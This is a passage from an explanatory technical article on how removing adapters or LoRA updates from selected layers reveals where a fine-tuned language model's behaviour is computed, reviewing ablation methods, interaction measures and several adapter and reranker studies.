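# What removing layers shows about where a language model's fine-tuned behaviour is computed

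## Layers, adapters and what redundancy would mean

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained on a large body of text. Developers use it to teach the model something new, such as another language, a classification task or when to refuse requests. The model before fine-tuning is the base model, and the adapted behaviour is whatever the fine-tuned model does that the base model does not. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Fine-tuning usually changes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in many of those layers at once.

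To find out which layers compute a fine-tuned behaviour, a researcher can remove the fine-tuned change from one layer and see what the model loses. It often loses very little, as Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues found in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) when they removed small trained modules from one layer at a time. This could be because the layers hold copies of the same thing, because each layer supplies a small share of a total that is larger than the behaviour needs, or because the behaviour comes from somewhere else.

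### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding. Each layer, or block, then has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. If F stands for everything one layer computes, the layer turns x into x + F(x), and after three layers the stream is

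x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + F₃(x₂).

A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Because the stream is a sum, a model can often run with a layer missing, since the other terms are still there and the vector still has the right number of entries. But removing one term changes the others. Without F₁, the second layer receives x₀ instead of x₁, so its output changes, and so does the third layer's. The measured effect of a removal is therefore the missing term plus the resulting changes in later layers, including any self-repair, in which later parts of the model offset some of the loss. Distant layers can also depend on each other because information stays in the stream until some layer cancels it, so layer 20 can use what layer 3 added.

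In the usual design, every layer's output is added to the stream with a fixed weight of one, but some recent models combine the outputs differently. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed weights with learned ones that each layer applies to the outputs before it, and Kimi's 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model uses this method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that widen the stream and mix its strands between layers. It is less clear what "going around a layer" means in such a model, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

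### What fine-tuning adds to a layer

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write this as Φ₀ becoming Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself, 175 billion for GPT-3. Other methods save memory and storage by confining the change to a small addition to the model. They also suit removal experiments, because the experimenter knows exactly where most of the change is.

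An adapter is a small module that developers insert into a layer and train while the layer's original weights stay fixed. Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, used adapters to teach an English model other languages. Theirs sit at the end of each layer and turn the stream x into

x + W₂σ(W₁x).

The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a much shorter one, σ is a nonlinear function (here it sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ maps the result back to full length. If the full vector has 1,024 numbers and the shorter one, called the bottleneck, has 64, the two matrices hold about 131,000 weights per layer. The older design by Houlsby and colleagues puts two adapters in each layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part, before either output joins the stream. Each of these adapters has an internal bypass, so when its weights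 are near zero it passes its input on almost unchanged. Training starts from that state, so the model at first behaves like the base model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, inserts no module. Training leaves a weight matrix W as it was and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product (times a fixed scaling factor) is the update:

W + BA.

GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 entries, so a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 2, B and A together hold 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. B starts at zero, so LoRA training also begins from the base model. Developers can add BA to W before deploying the model and subtract it later to recover the original matrix.

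With either method, the small addition may not be the only change to the model. Houlsby and colleagues also trained the normalisation parameters, which rescale the stream, and a final classification layer. Alabi and colleagues also trained the input and output embeddings. Removing every adapter from such a model therefore does not restore the base model, and part of the adapted behaviour may lie in the other trained parameters, which remain.

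### Four interventions

Zeroing an adapter means setting W₂σ(W₁x) to zero, so that x passes to the next layer as the base weights left it. In the Houlsby design, the experimenter has to keep the adapter's internal skip connection, because zeroing the module's entire output would also erase what the attention or feed-forward part had computed. Reverting a layer means restoring its base weights, so that W replaces either W + BA or the weights produced by full fine-tuning. Both interventions remove only what fine-tuning added and keep the layer's original computation.

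Skipping a layer removes more than reverting it to its base weights does. The layer's output changes from x + F(x) to x, so the base model's computation is lost along with the fine-tuned change. Suppose a model fine-tuned on French fails when an experimenter skips layer 10. The layer may contain something specific to French, or it may do something the base model needs for any text. Skipping the same layer in the base model helps to separate these possibilities. If skipping the layer has no effect, neither the base computation nor the fine-tuned change was necessary there, whereas a null result from reverting shows only that the change was unnecessary.

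The fourth intervention, mean ablation, replaces an output with its average over many inputs. It removes whatever depends on the particular input and keeps the constant part, which is why *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls it the conservative choice compared with zeroing. If fine-tuning trained a layer to push every output in one direction, such as towards German words or a formal tone, the average taken from the fine-tuned model contains that push, so mean ablation does not remove it.

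The best replacement for a removed part depends on what counts as "absent". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most parts of a network. Adapters are an exception, because an untrained adapter contributes zero. For whole layers and their parts, the choice of replacement can largely determine the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried, and "spoofing" is the harm done by a replacement value that gives later parts misleading input. They searched for the constant that did the least damage to each part of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on one task. For the median part, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33.0% as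 much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from zeroing was spoofing.

### Necessary, sufficient, redundant, distributed

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) gives two working definitions. A set of parts is necessary if removing only that set lowers performance, and sufficient if keeping only that set preserves performance. For a fine-tuned change, these definitions become two tests. The omit test removes the change from one place and leaves it everywhere else. The keep test leaves the change in one place only. "Sufficient" is weaker here than in the original definition, because the other layers still run on their base weights during a keep test. Passing therefore shows only that a layer is sufficient given an intact base model.

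Heimersheim and Nanda stress that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If an output requires both A and B, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either is enough on its own, neither is necessary, and removing them one at a time leaves the output unchanged.

Parts are redundant when each can do the job with the others gone. A behaviour is distributed when many layers contribute to it, whether or not any of them is dispensable. The two are easy to confuse. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example of redundancy from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If one child hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Mueller thinks such exact redundancy is probably not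 the usual case in networks, where several causes of one effect tend to add up and each makes a measurable difference. If that is right, researchers should look for a small but consistent loss from each removal, and recording that loss as "no effect" discards evidence.

### Four toy models

Suppose that the fine-tuned changes in three layers, A, B and C, each add 2 to a score, giving a total of 6, and that the adapted behaviour appears whenever the score is above 3. Removing the change from any one layer lowers the score to 4, so the behaviour survives, but removing it from two lowers the score to 2 and the behaviour disappears. An experimenter who tested one layer at a time would therefore see no loss of the behaviour, although all three layers contribute to it and none could produce it alone. The behaviour is distributed across the layers, which are not redundant in the strict sense, because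 each is dispensable only while the other two keep the score above 3.

Other arrangements give the same single-layer result. The three layers might add nothing, while retrained embeddings supply the 6. Or they might be backup copies that add 4 each, so that any one is enough. A chain gives a different result, because B works only on A's output and C works only on B's output. The score is 6 if the chain is whole and 0 if it is broken.

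| Toy model | Nothing removed | One layer removed | Two removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shares (2 each) | 6, present | 4, present | 2, absent | 0, absent |
| Unused layers (0 each, 6 from elsewhere) | 6, present | 6, present | 6, present | 6, present |
| Backup copies (4 each) | 12, present | 8, present | 4, present | 0, absent |
| Chain (6 if unbroken) | 6, present | 0, absent | 0, absent | 0, absent |

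In three of the four possible arrangements, the behaviour survives the loss of one layer. Surviving single removals therefore rules out only the chain. Removing two layers identifies the arrangement in which each layer contributes a small share. Removing all three distinguishes backup copies from layers that were never involved.

Real models have too many layers to test every combination. A 24-layer model has 276 pairs of layers and nearly 17 million sets. Experimenters therefore tend to remove spans, which are runs of consecutive layers, because a 24-layer model has only 300 of them. The keep test needs even fewer runs, one per layer. A layer that holds a backup copy of the behaviour passes, while a layer that contributes only a small share, or one step in a chain, fails. Unused layers can also pass, so the experimenter also needs to check that the behaviour disappears when the change is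 removed from every layer.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study close relatives of these models, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They show that disrupting parts of a working model can identify every part of an AND or ADDER gate but not every part of an OR gate. Small shares are ADDER parts, so by their account single removals should find them. Single removals found nothing in the toy model because the experimenter recorded only whether the behaviour was present, which hid the fall in the score from 6 to 4.

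### Measuring the interaction

Let E(S) be the loss when an experimenter removes the set of parts S. The interaction between two parts is the loss from removing both, minus the two separate losses:

I(A,B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

The loss is 1 if the behaviour vanishes and 0 if it stays. The loss from removing two parts together, minus the loss from removing each alone, is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for two of the small shares, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for two links of the chain, and 0 for two unused layers. A positive value means that either part can make up for the loss of the other. A negative value means that each part contributes only when the other is present.

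Any two of the three backup copies also give 0, since the third is still enough. Their redundancy appears only when A and B are treated as one part and C as the other, which gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that in general the loss from removing a set equals the sum of the single losses plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group within it. A table of pairs can therefore miss redundancy among three or more layers.

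The sign of the interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Removing two small shares together lowers the raw score by 4, and removing either one alone lowers it by 2, so their interaction on that scale is 0. If the threshold for the behaviour rises from 3 to 5, each single removal leaves a score of 4 and abolishes the behaviour. The yes-or-no interaction then becomes 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, as for a chain, though the layers have not changed.

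Smooth measures have a milder form of the same problem. Many experiments report perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, where lower is better. If a model has a perplexity of 10, and removing either of two layers raises the average loss by 0.5 while removing both raises it by 1.0, the effects on loss are exactly additive. But perplexity rises by about 6.5 for each layer alone and by 17.2 for both, which is 4.2 more than the sum and looks like an interaction. Accuracy tends to err in the other direction once it is close to chance, because removing a second layer can't lower it much further.

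Both signs occur in real networks. The evidence comes mostly from attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention part, in models that nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eleven heads that help GPT-2 small choose the right name to end a sentence about two people. The model's margin in favour of the right name was 2.57. Removing the heads one at a time reduced it by a total of 0.67, and removing them together reduced it by 1.30, while the effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. On the same task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured 36 pairs in which one head relies on information from another, and all 36 interactions were negative. They also found that three heads labelled as backups in earlier work had almost no interaction with the heads they supposedly back up, so joint removal is still needed to test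 such labels. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found non-negligible interactions between heads and feed-forward parts in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though in only three cases.

Redundancy cannot be assumed either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the parts that four models use to represent whether a thing is alive, then searched the rest for a compact backup. It found essentially none, though the search could have missed a large, diffuse one.

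The meaning of "redundancy" can vary between studies. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), on a model of cell biology, uses the word for joint effects smaller than the sum of the single ones. In the formula above, that is a negative interaction, which is the sign a chain produces.

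## Removing trained adapters from runs of layers

Houlsby and colleagues proposed adapters as a way to fit one model to many tasks while training few parameters for each, and they tested which adapters mattered. They trained adapters with a bottleneck size of 64 in BERT-base, a 12-layer model from Google, on two tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers then removed the trained adapters from one run of layers at a time and measured accuracy again without further training.

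Removing the adapters from any single layer lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Removing all of them lowered it to 37% on MNLI and 69% on CoLA, the scores a model gets by always giving the most common answer. Adapters in the lower layers mattered less than those in the higher ones. On MNLI, the model did almost as well without the adapters in the first five layers (0–4). Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that adapters perform well because they automatically prioritise the higher layers.

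### Reading the grid of spans

Houlsby and colleagues plotted their results as a heatmap. The row gives the first layer to lose its adapters and the column gives the last, so the cell in row 3, column 6 shows the effect of removing the adapters from layers 3 to 6 together. The colour gives the fall in accuracy relative to the intact model. Single-layer removals lie on the diagonal, and the top-right cell shows the removal of all the adapters. The cells below the diagonal, nearly half the total, are meaningless because a span cannot end before it starts. They are set to 0, so a reader can easily mistake them for harmless removals.

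Each step to the right along a row adds one layer to the span. A sharp change of colour can mean that the added layer is important or that too few adapters remain. The diagonal cells, which each cover a single layer, help distinguish these two cases. The interaction between two neighbouring layers is the value of their joint cell minus the sum of their diagonal values.

The same calculation works for the whole model. Adapters of this size reached 83.7% on MNLI, so the model lost 56% of its accuracy when all of them were removed. Removing the adapters from one layer at a time lost at most 2% each time, so the twelve separate losses add up to at most 24%. The joint loss is more than twice that, which is a strongly positive interaction, and the floor at 37% can only have made it look smaller. The same inference doesn't hold for CoLA, because constant answers already score 69% there. The adapters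 therefore account for at most 31 points, and twelve small losses could add up to most of that.

The heatmap covers only runs of neighbouring layers, so it cannot show whether two distant layers, such as 3 and 10, can each compensate for the loss of the other. Any run that includes both also includes the six layers between them, and the experimenter could not tell which removals caused the effect.

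### Removing adapters afterwards and training without them

Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterDrop*, removed the lower adapters, which have little effect, to save computation. When several tasks share a model whose lower layers have no adapters, those layers compute the same thing for every task and need to run only once. Rücklé and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT, on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI and CoLA. They started with ordinary adapters in every layer, removed them from the bottom up, and averaged the share of the original performance that remained.

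| Lowest layers without adapters | Performance kept | Extra loss from the latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.0% | – |
| 6 | 82.2% | 6.8 points |
| 7 | 74.6% | 7.6 points |
| 8 | 64.5% | 10.1 points |
| 9 | 54.5% | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 49.3% | 5.2 points |
| 11 | 43.3% | 6.0 points |

The first five removals together lowered the score by 11 points, or about 2 each, and the eighth alone lowered it by 10. The losses shrink after the ninth, probably because several GLUE tasks offer only two answers, so guessing is right about half the time.

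Bottom-up removal doesn't show whether removing the eighth adapter lowers performance so much because of its position or because seven others are already gone. In BERT, removing a single adapter from any layer lowered performance by at most 2%, which suggests that the number already missing matters a good deal. The comparison is loose, since the models and measures differ.

Rücklé and colleagues also trained models that never had adapters in the first five layers. These kept 97.1% of the original performance, against 89.0% for models whose adapters were removed from those layers after training. The task therefore hardly needed adapters there, and about three quarters of the loss from late removal (8 points of 11) came from the remaining adapters having learned to work with the missing ones. In another version, the number of bottom layers without adapters varied at random between training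 batches, and the model kept 95.4% with five layers dropped. How well a model tolerates removal thus depends partly on its training, and a removal experiment on one trained model measures what that model depends on.

In an appendix to *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé and colleagues report training a single set of adapter weights and using it in all twelve layers. This shared adapter averaged 83.0 on GLUE, against 85.35 for separate weights, with about a twelfth of the parameters. A wider shared adapter reached 84.4. These scores could reflect either backup copies or small shares that add up across layers, because each layer applies the same weights to a different state of the residual stream and so may contribute something different.

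Which layers can do without their adapters also depends on the task. Rücklé and colleagues tested a method that learns to combine adapters from all eight tasks in each layer. On RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove these combinations from the first five layers and still do better than with a single-task adapter. On CoLA, removing them from the first layer alone lost that advantage. They call CoLA the most extreme case and point to earlier evidence that some linguistic tasks rely heavily on the first layers. In *UDApter*, Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) used adapters to adapt a classifier from one kind of text to another. They found comparable performance without the adapters in layers 1–6 of BERT-base.

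### Adapting an English model to other languages

Alabi and colleagues applied the span test to adapters that adapt an English model to a new language, a larger change than training it to classify sentences. They trained a 24-layer model from scratch on English Wikipedia, then a separate set of adapters for each of German, French, Hebrew and Arabic, on about 142 million tokens per language.

Alabi and colleagues first measured how much each adapter adds to the residual stream. For 6,500 tokens at random positions, they compared the length (L2 norm) of the adapter's output vector with the lengths of the stream and the feed-forward output. The adapter outputs were much shorter than the stream and about as long as the feed-forward outputs. The adapter outputs grew longer towards the top of the model, but so did the stream. In the last layers, they were longer for Arabic and Hebrew than for German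 and French, which the researchers took as a sign that more distant languages need larger updates.

However, the size of a layer's update is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. *Frames2LoRA* (2026), which generates LoRA updates that store a video in a vision-language model, zeroed those updates one layer at a time. Removing large updates from some early layers barely changed the score, while removing comparable or smaller updates from several later layers changed it more.

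Alabi and colleagues then zeroed the adapters one span at a time and measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. Removing a single adapter usually had little effect on perplexity, but removing either of the last two raised it above 100 in all four languages. Removing longer runs raised perplexity more. At most depths, removing three consecutive adapters raised it by up to 25 points for Arabic and Hebrew, and by under 10 for German and French.

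The abstract describes this as skipping small groups of adapters "without decreasing adaptation performance". That is too strong, because in many cases the plotted losses are modest but real. Even small losses matter for judging redundancy, since every removal should cause one if each layer contributes a small share of the adaptation, while removing unused layers should cause none.

Alabi and colleagues suggest that adapters for a distant language "do more work", so removing them raises perplexity more. But the same increase in average loss also raises perplexity by more points when perplexity starts higher. For example, an increase of about 0.41 in average loss takes perplexity from 20 to 30, or from 50 to 75. Adaptation worked less well for Hebrew and Arabic, so their starting perplexity was probably higher, and some of the gap between the languages may come from measuring perplexity instead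 of loss.

The perplexity scale also exaggerates the contrast between removing single adapters and removing long runs, because effects that add up in the loss look like an interaction in perplexity. Alabi's plots alone therefore don't show whether the effects of removing adapters add up steadily or the adapters are redundant.

Alabi and colleagues report two replications in the appendix. In one, they adapted the English model with LoRA in the feed-forward parts instead of adapters. In the other, they adapted mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, to Amharic, Khmer, Odia and Santali, whose scripts it could barely process. Both showed the same general pattern as before, in that removing the additions from one layer had little effect and removing them from long runs of layers had a considerable one. The losses were generally smaller in mBERT, which Alabi and colleagues attribute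 to its multilingual training and its easier task of filling in hidden words using the text on both sides.

### Why the last adapters matter most

The last two layers also stood out in a second experiment on the same models. Alabi and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the stream at the last token after each layer, a method called vocabulary projection or the logit lens. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens belonged to the target language. They identified Hebrew and Arabic tokens by script, and German and French ones by how often each token appears in text of each language. Few of the ten were in the target language from the second layer until the last two, where the share rose steeply. Models adapted with LoRA showed the same pattern.

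Alabi and colleagues conclude that the adapted model builds its prediction mostly in English and shifts to the new language at the end. Earlier exposure to other languages weakens this pattern somewhat. When they added 1% of the German data to the base model's original training, more German tokens appeared in the middle layers, but the jump at the end remained. In mBERT, the share of tokens in the target language reached as much as 60% in the middle layers before rising again at the last layer.

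The removals and the projections seem to confirm each other, but both depend on the output matrix, which Alabi and colleagues retrained together with the adapters. That training required only the final state of the stream to suit the matrix. Earlier states may contain a lot of information about the German sentence even if they score poorly on German tokens, and the scores can jump while the states change gradually. Alabi and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is approximate, but they argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because target-language tokens are also rare in the upper-middle layers, where the approximation is better.

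The retrained matrix also makes the jump in perplexity harder to interpret. Zeroing the last adapter gives the matrix a kind of vector it did not receive in training, and no later adapter can correct it. Perplexity may rise above 100 because the last adapter is mainly responsible for producing German, or because the matrix and the adapter had become fitted to each other, so that neither works alone. Alabi and colleagues also trained a set of adapters on English, which could have served as a control, but their removal results cover only the other languages. If removing the last English adapter did similar damage, the damage would have little to do with learning a language.

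In question answering, too, the last adapters seem to matter most. In *Parameter-Efficient Abstractive Question Answering over Tables or Text*, Pal, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2022) used BART-large, which has a 12-layer encoder that reads the input and a 12-layer decoder that writes the answer using the encoder's final output. They trained adapters in both to answer questions about Wikipedia tables, which they flattened into a sequence of column names and values, and about summaries of stories.

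Pal and colleagues first deleted adapters from the bottom of the encoder and decoder together, the same number from each. They then tried 36 combinations, deleting the lowest 7 to 12 adapters in the encoder and the lowest 7 to 12 in the decoder. The scores, which measure overlap with reference answers, hardly fell until the deletions reached the last one or two layers. Deleting every encoder adapter did far more damage than deleting every decoder adapter, and they concluded that the last encoder adapter is indispensable.

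Pal and colleagues' design does not establish this. Every combination they tested that lacks the last encoder adapter also lacks the other eleven, so the comparison is between one encoder adapter and none. Perhaps any one of the twelve would have been enough.

They also don't say whether they trained the remaining adapters further after each deletion. On the table questions, BART still did well with one adapter in the encoder and one in the decoder, whereas RoBERTa with only its last adapter kept 43.3% of its performance. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but further training would explain the gap. In that case, the BART results would show how few adapters are enough to learn the task, but would reveal little about how a fully adapted model uses all of its adapters.

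Removing the last adapters also sometimes helps. *AdapterFusion* (2020) cites earlier work in which dropping them considerably improved zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, where a model learns a task in one language and performs it in another without examples in that language. Preliminary results with the paper's own method, which combines adapters from several tasks, were similar. One possible reason is that the last adapter is fitted most closely to the output wanted in training, which is useful only when the test requires the same kind of output.

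Later experiments, most of them with LoRA, differ on which depth matters most. *Train More Parameters But Mind Their Placement* (2024), another study of language adaptation, got its best results on prompts with five worked examples by training LoRA in only the last two layers. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) zeroed updates layer by layer and found the largest effects on the output from the middle of the model onwards. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), which trained models on human preferences, the middle third of the layers mattered most for the training objective. *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* (2025) proposes dropping the updates above a chosen "boundary layer" after training.

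### What stayed in place

Alabi and colleagues kept the retrained embeddings in place whenever they removed adapters, and those embeddings encoded part of each model's adaptation to its new language. For mBERT, they built a new tokenizer and added its tokens to the vocabulary, so the embeddings for those tokens came entirely from the adaptation. A small drop in performance after removing three adapters shows that the model works nearly as well with just the embeddings and the other 21 adapters, but it doesn't show how much the embeddings and the adapters each contribute.

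In BERT, the trained normalisation parameters and the classifier stayed in place. The normalisation parameters are few, about 40,000, but when Houlsby and colleagues trained them without any adapters, performance was only about 3.5% lower on CoLA and 4% lower on MNLI. Yet in the model trained with adapters, the same kind of parameters could not maintain performance on the task once all the adapters were removed. How well these parameters can learn a task alone is therefore weak evidence of what they do in a model that learned it another way.

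The classifier raises a difficulty much like that of Alabi's output matrix, because it was trained on adapted states. Given unfamiliar states, it may give the same answer every time, even if those states still contain much of the information it needs. The fall to 37% shows that the trained model depends on its adapters as a group. Retraining only the classifier on the model without adapters would show how much of the fall came from the mismatch between the classifier and the unfamiliar states.

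### Whether adapters have a channel of their own

One version of the chain would fit the late appearance of the target language. The adapters might build up a German prediction in a part of the residual stream that the English model does not use, until the last adapters move it to where the output matrix can read it. Alabi and colleagues tested this idea, which they call an isolated subspace.

Alabi and colleagues collected hidden states with and without adapters and ranked the vector's 1,024 entries by how much their averages differed between the two. Using a small number of the top entries, a simple classifier could tell adapted states from unadapted ones with high accuracy, and more easily for Hebrew and Arabic. When they zeroed the top-ranked entries in the adapters' outputs, perplexity rose dramatically, but it also rose substantially when they zeroed random or lowest-ranked entries.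 Replacing the entries with an average instead of zero gave similar results. They therefore rejected the hypothesis that the adapters work through a few entries of their own, since removing the other entries should then have done little harm.

The experiment rules out a private channel made of particular entries of the vector, but not one made of particular directions. A subspace can run diagonally across all the entries, just as the line y = x has only one dimension but uses both axes of a graph. Zeroing random entries would damage such a subspace even if it were isolated.

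Alabi and colleagues also looked for evidence that adapters build on the English model's structure. At each layer, they found the two directions along which the English states varied most (the first two principal components). When they plotted words along those directions, English words grouped visibly by part of speech, and German and French words in the adapted models formed similar groups. They also computed the main directions separately for each language, and the cosine similarity with the English directions was about 0.6 in almost all layers.

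Two random vectors with this many dimensions would have a cosine similarity of around 0.025, so the structures are clearly related. They are still far from identical, since 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, and the comparison covers only the two languages closest to English. But it makes sense that adapters would work within the existing structure, because all the attention and feed-forward layers between them kept their English weights and had to process the adapters' output.

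### Which toy models the results exclude

In a strict chain, removing any one link destroys the behaviour. BERT's adapters do not form such a chain, since no single removal lowered performance by more than 2%, and neither do the first 22 adapters in the language models. The last two might, because removing either one does severe damage, as it would in a chain. But the same damage could occur if each adapter contributed a very large share of the behaviour, or if removing it caused a mismatch with the output matrix. The usual check is whether removing both does more damage than removing one, but Alabi's plots cannot show this because they cap the rise in perplexity at 100.

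Removing every adapter from BERT lowered performance, which also rules out the possibility that the full set was unused. If the normalisation parameters and the classifier had produced the behaviour on their own, performance would not have dropped. The adapters in layers 0–4 may still do almost nothing on MNLI, because removing them caused no noticeable loss.

If the adapters were exact backup copies of one another, removing them would cause no loss until the last copy was gone. RoBERTa's performance instead declined with each further removal from the fifth layer up, and the model kept less than half of its performance with only the last adapter left, so that adapter is not a full copy of the rest. Partial backups are harder to rule out, because two or three neighbouring layers that compensate for one another would also produce the positive interaction in BERT.

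The results overall best fit an account in which each layer's adapter contributes a small share of the fine-tuned behaviour, with unequal shares that tend to be larger in the upper layers. This account predicts that removing the adapter from almost any single layer slightly narrows the right answer's margin over the alternatives. Accuracy is too coarse a measure to test that prediction.

A keep test on each layer would help distinguish unequal shares from partial backups. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran both omit and keep tests on the same LoRA model. It found regions where the update helps on its own, but where omitting it from the fully fine-tuned model has little effect.

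## Undoing LoRA updates in selected layers

LoRA makes the omit and keep tests easy to run because an experimenter can switch an update off by setting B to zero, then switch it back on. Researchers have done this to models that rank search results, answer questions, solve maths problems and play a text game. They found the important layers at quite different depths.

### The omit and keep tests in practice

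The experimenter first scores the model with every update on and with every update off. The omit loss of a part S, which might be an attention head, a layer or a span, is how far the score falls below the fully fine-tuned model's when only the updates in S are off. The keep gain is how far the score rises above the base model's when only the updates in S are on. If f is the score with a given set of updates on, then

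omit loss = f(all) − f(all except S)

keep gain = f(S) − f(none).

If each update adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, the keep gain equals the omit loss. The keep gain minus the omit loss measures the interaction between S and all the other updates together. Suppose the behaviour is scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. If S and the other updates can each produce the behaviour alone, S has a keep gain of 1 and an omit loss of 0. If the behaviour needs both, S has a keep gain of 0 and an omit loss of 1. If S makes one of several small contributions, both numbers can be 0.

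*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find OR gates, whose connections show up when researchers restore parts of a disrupted model but not when they disrupt a working one. Such work usually restores activations, the values a model computes on a particular input, rather than weights. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored activation in a late layer already reflects what the earlier layers computed. A LoRA keep test is stricter because a late layer that keeps its update still receives its input from earlier layers running on base weights.

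Both tests compare fine-tuned weights with base weights. The drop in performance after reverting a layer therefore measures how much fine-tuning that layer helped. Zeroing a layer's output also removes what the layer did before fine-tuning, so the drop includes that damage too.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, showed that it matters whether the weights outside a chosen set are returned to their base values or set to zero. They used an optimisation procedure to find a small set of weights in a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base that would preserve task performance when copied into the base model. Sets of 0.01% of the weights preserved at least 95% of that performance. When the researchers set the remaining weights to zero instead, even sets containing 90% of the weights kept none of the skill. Models trained with AdamW, a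 widely used optimiser, had no small sets that worked well unless training also penalised changes to the weights.

Reverting some of the updates can itself still do some harm, because the remaining updates were trained to work with the missing ones, as the adapters in RoBERTa were.

### Attention updates in a reranker

Search engines often pick candidate passages with a fast method, then order them with a slower model called a reranker. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan studied one such reranker, RankLLaMA-7B, in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (August 2026). It is a Llama 2 model that scores how relevant a passage is to a query. Each of its 32 layers has 32 attention heads, and LoRA updates both the attention weights and the MLP in every layer. The researchers reverted only attention weights and kept the MLP updates in every layer throughout.

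They ran both tests on every head, every layer and every window of six consecutive layers. For layers and windows, they used 50 queries with 100 passages each, one relevant and 99 chosen at random. For the 1,024 heads, they used only 10 passages per query to save computation.

Their main measure was NDCG, which here depends only on the relevant passage's rank. It is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The base model scored 0.199 and the fine-tuned model 0.911. A random order would average about 0.21, so the base model had no useful ranking ability and the whole gain of 0.712 is adapted behaviour. Removing one head or layer often leaves the order unchanged, so the researchers also measured the margin between the relevant passage's score and the others. Fine-tuning raised it from −0.2 to 8.8.

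In the single-layer omit tests, reverting layer 14 or layer 29 reduced the margin most. Among the windows, reverting layers 13–18 caused the largest drop in NDCG, and windows in roughly the first 20 layers generally mattered more than later ones. Several heads in the upper layers did slightly better with their base weights.

In the keep tests, nearly all single layers gave about the same gain, except layers 14 and 29, which stood out again. Keeping a window within layers 10–18 raised NDCG by over 0.4, more than half of the full gain. Windows of three or four layers gave similar results. In a version trained separately for whole documents, layers 7–16 were the important ones, and keeping them recovered over 70% of the gain.

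Perlman and colleagues also found that the windows that mattered most were those where fine-tuning had increased attention to rare words (a rank correlation of 0.92 in the keep tests). But neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, so the 27 windows amount to far fewer than 27 independent observations.

Some regions were sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers suggest that this reflects redundancy in the network.

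### The missing baseline

That reading has a problem, because the MLP updates were on during every keep test. Keep gains should be measured against a model with all its MLP updates on and all its attention updates off. Perlman and colleagues subtracted the score of the base model, which has neither kind of update, and they report no score for a model with MLP updates alone. Every keep gain therefore includes whatever effect the MLP updates have by themselves. A shared effect would also help explain why nearly all the single layers gave the same gain.

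It also makes every region look more redundant than it is. If the attention updates in a region did nothing, that region would still show a large keep gain, because of the MLP updates, and no omit loss. A region that held a backup copy would show the same pattern.

Tests on three other rerankers give an idea of how large the effect might be. In *How Relevance Emerges*, Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025) trained the rerankers with LoRA in both parts of every layer, turned off either all the attention updates or all the MLP updates, and measured NDCG on a standard search benchmark.

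| Updates left on | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
| MLP only | 0.434 | 0.439 | 0.626 |
| Attention only | 0.599 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
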